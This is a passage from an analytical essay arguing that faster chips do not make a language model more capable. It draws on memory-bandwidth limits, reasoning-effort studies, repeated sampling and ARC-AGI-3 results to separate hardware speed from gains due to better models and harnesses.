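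Speeding up only the environment has the same effect as slowing down the agent. Hutter compares it to having colleagues who answer your questions sooner. The agent knows more each time it makes a decision but has less time to think between pieces of news, so its decisions are better informed but less well reasoned. At some point an agent with limited computing power will receive more information than it can search through, and speeding up the environment further won't help.

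The last case, in which only the agent speeds up, is the one that matters for the argument about foresight. The agent has ten times as much subjective time to think about each observation, and Hutter expects it to make better decisions as a result. But it also gets less information per step of thought, since observations that used to arrive every 100 steps now arrive every 1,000. He suspects there is a limit to what an agent can do with limited information, although he finds this less clear than the limit in the previous case. The earlier examples suggest that the limit depends on the subject, since extra thinking helps far more with a chess position than with a record of coin tosses.

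Hutter concludes that a *speed explosion*, rapid growth in computing power, is not necessarily an intelligence explosion. He adds, echoing Vinge's example of a dog, that people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster.

### Where the line is hard to draw

Hutter separates speed from intelligence but concedes that the boundary between them is hard to draw. He considers two programs that always give the same answers, one sooner than the other. It seems odd to call the faster one more intelligent, and by his and Legg's measure it isn't. But if both had to meet a deadline, the slower one would sometimes fail to answer, so they would no longer behave alike and the faster one would deserve the higher score.

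Many AI programs are also *anytime algorithms*, which can be stopped at any point to give an answer and tend to give a better one the longer they run. A faster machine lets such a program give better answers in the same time, so an observer who sees only the answers can't tell a faster machine from a cleverer one. The gain from speed depends on the program and the problem. In noughts and crosses, a program soon finds a perfect strategy and further computing is useless. In well-defined problems of search and planning, some programs would eventually reach the best possible answer. In realistic problems that involve learning, Hutter says, they tend to level off at answers that are not the best. AIXI is the exception, because it would make the best decision in any situation if it had infinite computing power, but a machine with finite power can't run it, however fast it is. How much today's language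 models gain from longer reasoning has to be measured.

Hutter suggests a way to tell whether minds are more intelligent than people or only faster. If intelligence has an upper limit and people are not far below it, then faster minds could differ from us only in speed and information. People could record what such minds did, play it back in slow motion and understand it. If people could not understand the recording at any speed, the minds would be doing something better than fast human thinking. He doubts that people are close to the limit but says he cannot rule it out.

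Even this test gives an unclear answer for chess. A person who checked one position a second, day and night, would need more than two years to follow one second of Stockfish's search in its match with AlphaZero. Someone patient enough could in principle confirm every step, which makes Stockfish's advantage look like speed. But a player who sees only the move and has an afternoon to study it may never find out why it works.

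## Language models: faster chips, longer reasoning and better models

Speed is easier to separate from skill in language models than in chess. A faster chess computer also searches further ahead, but companies now sell the same trained language model at several speeds. A company can run a model on faster chips, let it do more computation on each question, or replace it with a better model. Only faster chips leave the answers unchanged, although people loosely call all three changes faster AI.

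### How a model writes

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. It passes the text so far through all its layers and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) describes this as a sequential chain, because each token depends on all the earlier ones. More chips can therefore generate more answers at once, but the tokens within each answer still have to be generated in order.

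Much of the time goes on moving numbers rather than calculating with them. The chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory for every token. When it writes a single answer, it uses each weight only once before the next token, which leaves its arithmetic units idle, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. On the standard account, the time per token is about

*t* = (*W* + *K*)/*B*,

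where *W* is the size of the weights, *K* is the size of the intermediate results that the model stores about the text so far, and *B* is the rate at which memory delivers data. The formula has no term for clock speed. If the weights take up 16 gigabytes, the stored results are negligible and the memory delivers 3,200 gigabytes a second, each token takes 5 ms. A chip with the same memory and twice the clock speed would still take 5 ms.

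Faster memory also helps less than the formula suggests. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured fairly small models generating text for one user at a time. Nvidia's modest L4 chip reached about 81 per cent of its memory's top speed, but the more powerful H100 reached only 27 per cent. At those rates, a chip with ten times the memory speed would generate text only 3.3 times as fast. The largest models need many chips, which exchange small messages for every token. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) finds that the delay in sending these messages matters more than how much data the links can carry.

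### Tokens per second

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024), Ege Erdil used delays like these to estimate how fast a model could write. He assumed that each token takes about 200 large multiplications in sequence, and that each multiplication takes at least 0.1 ms if the chip is to work efficiently. That makes 20 ms per token, or 50 tokens a second.

Two years later, the fastest systems were well past that figure. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service running its model GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times its standard speed. If Sol also needs 200 multiplications in sequence for each token, each multiplication takes less than 7 millionths of a second at top speed. The service uses chips from Cerebras, each as large as a whole silicon wafer. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026) reports that the weights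 stay in memory on the wafers, so the system doesn't have to fetch them from outside for every token. Ordinary chips have become faster too. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) reports that the later model GPT-6 Astra has a mode on Nvidia's chips that writes up to eight times faster than its standard one.

The table converts tokens to words using the rule of thumb that four tokens make about three English words. The human figures are rough averages.

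| Reader, speaker or writer | Words per second |
|---|---|
| Person typing quickly | 1 |
| Person speaking | 2.5 |
| Person reading silently | 4 |
| Model at Erdil's 50 tokens a second | 38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol at 750 tokens a second | 560 |

Sol at its fastest therefore writes about 140 times faster than a person reads and more than 200 times faster than a person speaks. Both factors are far below the ten million that comes from comparing a chip's clock with a neuron. A chip with a one-gigahertz clock ticks more than a million times while the model produces one token.

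Words per second is also an imperfect measure of thinking speed, because people do some of their thinking without words, and a model may write pages of working to solve a problem that a person solves at a glance. Erdil compares computation instead. He assumes the brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and a model needs 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup> per token, so a brain has the capacity to produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. He concluded that models did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. But people can't use their brains to produce tokens at that rate, and someone waiting for an answer cares how long it takes.

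Much faster machines may be possible. An engineer who works on AI chips replied to Erdil that hardware with a separate circuit for every weight could run a model about a million times faster than the brain. He calculated that running GPT-3.5 this way would take about 310,000 times the silicon of one H100. He doubts that anyone will build it, because companies earn more from slower chips that many users share. Erdil called the proposal speculative, partly because signals take time to cross so much silicon. The engineer answered that designers would divide the circuits among many chips.

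### The same answer, sooner

A model's probabilities for the next token depend on its weights and the text so far, not on how long the chip takes to calculate them. The same model on a faster chip should therefore give answers of the same quality. Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes a setting that makes some Claude models write up to 2.5 times faster at a higher price, with "no change to intelligence or capabilities".

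Er reports a test on GDP-Val, a set of tasks from professional work. With the same model and reasoning setting, the Ultrafast service finished 5.6 times faster with no loss of quality. Cerebras ran this test on its own product, but the result is to be expected from how models work. Er also reports that Sol answered 2,500 difficult exam questions in about 11 hours, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours. That comparison is weaker evidence about chips, because the models and the software around them were different.

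The GDP-Val speed-up was much smaller than 14-fold because the model also has to run programs and wait for the results. If writing did become 14 times faster, it must have taken about 88 per cent of the original time. In that case, even a chip that wrote instantly would make the tasks at most 8.7 times faster.

A faster chip only saves a forecaster time. If a model gives a strike a 70 per cent chance of ending this month, it will give the same forecast on a chip 14 times faster, so its Brier score will not change.

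### Letting a model reason for longer

Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer a question, as opposed to the computation used to train it. The simplest way to increase it is to let the model write out its reasoning before it answers. To multiply 47 by 36, a model can first write that 47 times 30 is 1,410 and that 47 times 6 is 282, then add them to get 1,692. Each token of reasoning takes another pass through the network, and later passes can use the tokens that earlier ones produced, so the extra computation can change the answer, which a faster chip alone cannot do.

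Some of the best measurements come from puzzles by ARC Prize, a foundation that designs tests of reasoning. In its first two tests, ARC-AGI-1 and the harder ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that raising that model's reasoning effort from high to maximum increased its score on ARC-AGI-2 from 88.3 to 90.4 per cent and left its score on ARC-AGI-1 at 97.5 per cent. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* states that models' scores typically level off as they reason for longer.

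*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of this work, found steeply diminishing returns above $2 a puzzle among the ten systems with known costs on ARC-AGI-1. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview solved 84.7 per cent of the puzzles at 17 cents each, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 90.5 per cent at $11.64 each, nearly 70 times as much. These are different models at different prices, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of longer reasoning alone. Some levelling-off is also unavoidable, since a system that scores 97.5 per cent has little left to gain.

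On some tasks, longer reasoning makes the answers worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested models on five tasks designed to expose such failures, because models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests however long they reasoned. One task was to predict students' marks from facts about their lives. With little reasoning, models relied mostly on hours of study, the best predictor. With more reasoning, they gave greater weight to facts such as sleep and stress, which sounded relevant but predicted the marks less well. Showing the models some solved examples largely corrected this. Because the tasks were designed to expose failures, they don't show how common the problem is, but predicting marks is close to the kind of prediction that faster machines should do better, according to the speed argument.

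Training affects how much a model gains from extra reasoning. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) tested models that answer questions about sounds. Without special training, a model's accuracy collapsed as its reasoning grew longer, and after standard training it fluctuated with no clear benefit. The researchers then rewarded the model for the quality of its reasoning as well as for correct answers. Its accuracy peaked at 77.1 per cent with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning, about the length of a long sentence.

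These results fit Metaculus's finding that forecasting bots did better with more reasoning. More reasoning helps a model while it still has relevant steps to take, but once those run out, the model may go on to irrelevant ones.

### Trying many times

A model can also answer the same question many times, because the software usually picks tokens partly at random and each attempt comes out differently. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

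1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With a 1 per cent chance per attempt, 100 attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Extra attempts don't help with a problem that the model can never solve, and an average success rate doesn't show how many such problems there are. A model that solves 1 per cent of a large set of questions may have a 1 per cent chance on each, or it may always solve one question in a hundred and never solve the rest. In the second case, 100 attempts at every question would still solve only 1 per cent of them.

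A successful attempt is also useful only if someone can recognise it. This is easy for a password, because the right one opens the lock, but much harder for an essay or a medical diagnosis. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 1 per cent of wrong ones. If each of 100 attempts has a 1 per cent chance of being right, the checker will accept on average one right answer and about one wrong one, so about half of the answers it accepts will be wrong. Making more attempts doesn't improve that proportion.

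*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that generated many candidate solutions in several ways, including by writing programs, and then judged the reasoning behind them. It solved 72.9 per cent of the puzzles in ARC Prize's official test at $38.99 per puzzle, the best verified score at the time. GPT-5.2 Pro without this search had scored 54.2 per cent at $15.72 per puzzle. Extra attempts can therefore produce more correct answers when they are judged well. But a better model, Claude Opus 5, soon outperformed the search system, scoring 90.4 per cent in July 2026.

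This method suits puzzles because a machine can check each attempted rule against the example grids. It is much less suited to forecasting what people will do. If a machine writes 100 different accounts of what an official will decide next month, one of them may well be right, but the machine has no test to identify it until she decides. Choosing the most plausible account takes the same skill as making a good forecast.

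### Rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize's third test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, work out the goal and then win, over levels that become harder. The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each completed level it is

*S* = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)<sup>2</sup>,

where *a* is the number of actions the player took and *h* is the number a capable human took on first seeing the level. Later levels count for more. If a person needs 10 actions and a model needs 100, the model gets (10/100)<sup>2</sup>, or 1 per cent, for that level. Time does not enter the score, so moving a model to a faster chip would leave its result unchanged.

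Scores rose quickly in 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test in March, reported a best score of 0.50 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's results from September. These results depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and handles its notes. The standard harness is deliberately simple and the same for every company's model. Another harness, the "provider adapter", uses features that OpenAI designed to manage its models' memory.

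| Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, best in March | Standard | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Standard | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort, September | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort, September | Provider adapter | 99.9% |

Astra may have scored higher partly because it used more computing during the test. The March run of Opus 4.6 cost about $8,900, while Astra's run at maximum effort cost $26,098, about three times as much. But a weak model is cheap to test because ARC Prize stops it once it has used five times the typical human number of actions on a level, so it never reaches the later levels. The prices also come from different companies, so they are only a rough guide to the computing used.

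Astra's own results at different effort levels are more informative. On the standard harness, it scored 38.6 per cent at medium effort for $48,090 and 62.7 per cent at maximum effort for $26,098. More reasoning before each action seems to have saved so many actions that the whole run became cheaper. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 35.2 per cent, above Opus 5 at high effort. That run cost almost $50,000, so it wasn't a cheap one, but it suggests that much of the improvement was in the model. (The pattern isn't entirely tidy. At low effort Astra scored only 17.5 per cent, half its score with none.)

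A model can improve for several reasons. The costs above cover only running the models, and a newer model may have used far more computing in training. The March paper also warns that a developer could raise its score by training a model on many similar games. ARC Prize keeps the official games private, but anyone had been able to see the format in the public examples for months.

The failures of earlier models make a change in understanding plausible. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that those models often noticed what an action did but failed to turn it into a general rule. They also mistook the games for others from their training. A model confident in such a mistake can reason for longer without correcting it. Astra, by contrast, wrote compact notes on the objects, their positions and the rules, and used them to plan its actions.

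### Better software around the same model

The same model, Astra, scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with the other when ARC Prize tested both at the same time. The higher score was also cheaper, at $18,817. Across the games and effort levels that both harnesses solved, runs with the adapter used 49 per cent fewer tokens. Adapter runs were also about 3.7 times faster overall. Better software produced the gains in both speed and score, though a person who saw only the results might credit a faster machine.

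OpenAI had worked out why in July, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record became too long, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI changed the software to keep the reasoning and to summarise long records instead of cutting them. Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI was testing its own product, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra agree.

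The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter and reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort on the standard harness. The article also warns against the widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, because the two models used different harnesses.

A harness that helps a model with one game may also not help it with another. In the March paper, Opus 4.6 scored zero on a version of one game without a special harness and 97.1 per cent with a harness built by researchers at Duke. On another game it scored zero with and without the harness. The researchers had designed it around a few known games, so some of the skill it supplied came from them. OpenAI's memory features are more general, which makes Astra's gain more impressive, though ARC Prize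 still uses the standard harness to compare companies.

With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the typical human on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. So it learned these games from less evidence than people needed, which speed alone would not achieve. ARC Prize had expected that machines able to win would still need more exploration than people. The games follow fixed rules and contain no human opponent, so the result is good evidence that a machine can infer rules efficiently, but little evidence about whether it can infer what a person will do. Astra's best run also cost about $340 a game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried.

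Better models can also save time outside games. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can carry out tasks on a computer, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6 per cent in about 40 minutes a task, while Sol scored 65.7 per cent in about 75. OpenAI attributes the time saved to Astra's efficiency, not to a faster chip.

### How much algorithms have improved

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in AI, tried to measure how much improved methods contribute. They compared models from 2012 to 2023 by how well the models predicted the next word in unseen texts. They estimated that the computing needed to reach a given accuracy halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

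If the computing needed halves every eight months, five years of better methods reduce it by a factor of about 180. The factor is about 20 if halving takes 14 months and about 4,000 if it takes five, so the estimate is very uncertain over long periods. It also applies to predicting what people write, not what they will do next week. The improvement doesn't depend on faster chips, so a team could train a better model on its old computers by adopting the new methods.

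Ho and colleagues also found that growth in computing contributed more to progress over those years than better methods did. Their result supports both sides, because methods improved rapidly, but models would have improved much less if companies had not also used far more computing to train them.

### From speed to ability by an indirect route

The best reply in defense of speed is that a faster chip lets a company train a larger model in the same number of months, try more ideas and have a model do more reasoning before a deadline. Speed would then increase ability with some delay, even though a faster chip doesn't improve the answers of a given model.

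The simplest case in which speed helps is a task with a deadline. In ten minutes, a model that writes 50 tokens a second can produce 30,000 tokens, and one that writes 750 can produce 450,000. If an attempt takes the slower system the whole ten minutes and succeeds 1 per cent of the time, the faster system can make 15 attempts and has a 14 per cent chance of at least one success. The faster system is then more capable, provided someone can recognise a successful attempt. Its advantage disappears when the slower system has enough time to make all 15 attempts, or when further reasoning no longer helps.

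Chip speed affects training less directly, because training depends more on the total amount of computing than on the speed of any one chip. A company can divide the work among many chips, and 20,000 slow ones may do as much as 10,000 that are twice as fast, so Erdil recommends comparing total computing. Faster chips still help because each does more for its price, but a company with enough money can get a similar result by buying more of the slower ones.

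The case for speed is stronger in experiments. OpenAI's researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results in the morning. The company expects its Ultrafast service to let them repeat this cycle several times in a working day. A team that completed five cycles a day instead of one could build on 25 sets of results in a week instead of 5. But the service speeds up only the writing and analysis, so an experiment that involves training a model for eight hours still takes eight hours to run.

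Better models can also get more speed out of the same chips. Harris quotes Philippe Tillet, who leads OpenAI's work on running its models, as saying that Astra can write high-performance kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. A model that writes better kernels makes itself and its successors run faster, which leaves more computing for the next round of research. Tillet doesn't say how much of the recent speed-up came from Astra's own work. Better kernels can speed up a model only until it reaches the limits of the chip's memory and connections, after which further gains have to come from new chips.

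The indirect route convincingly explains how models become more capable, and those models may well predict people better. Its effect is easy to distinguish from that of speed because a model keeps its ability whether the chip is fast or slow. Sol scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, and Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the same harness. A chip 14 times faster would not have changed Sol's score, nor would a slower one have changed Astra's.

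How far this route leads depends on where the research gets its evidence. A team that wants a model to write better kernels can test thousands of them in a day, because it can time each one on the chip immediately. Researchers predicting how nine-year-olds will be doing at fifteen can try methods on old surveys just as quickly, but if those surveys lack the facts that matter, they have to collect new ones and wait six years for the children to turn fifteen.
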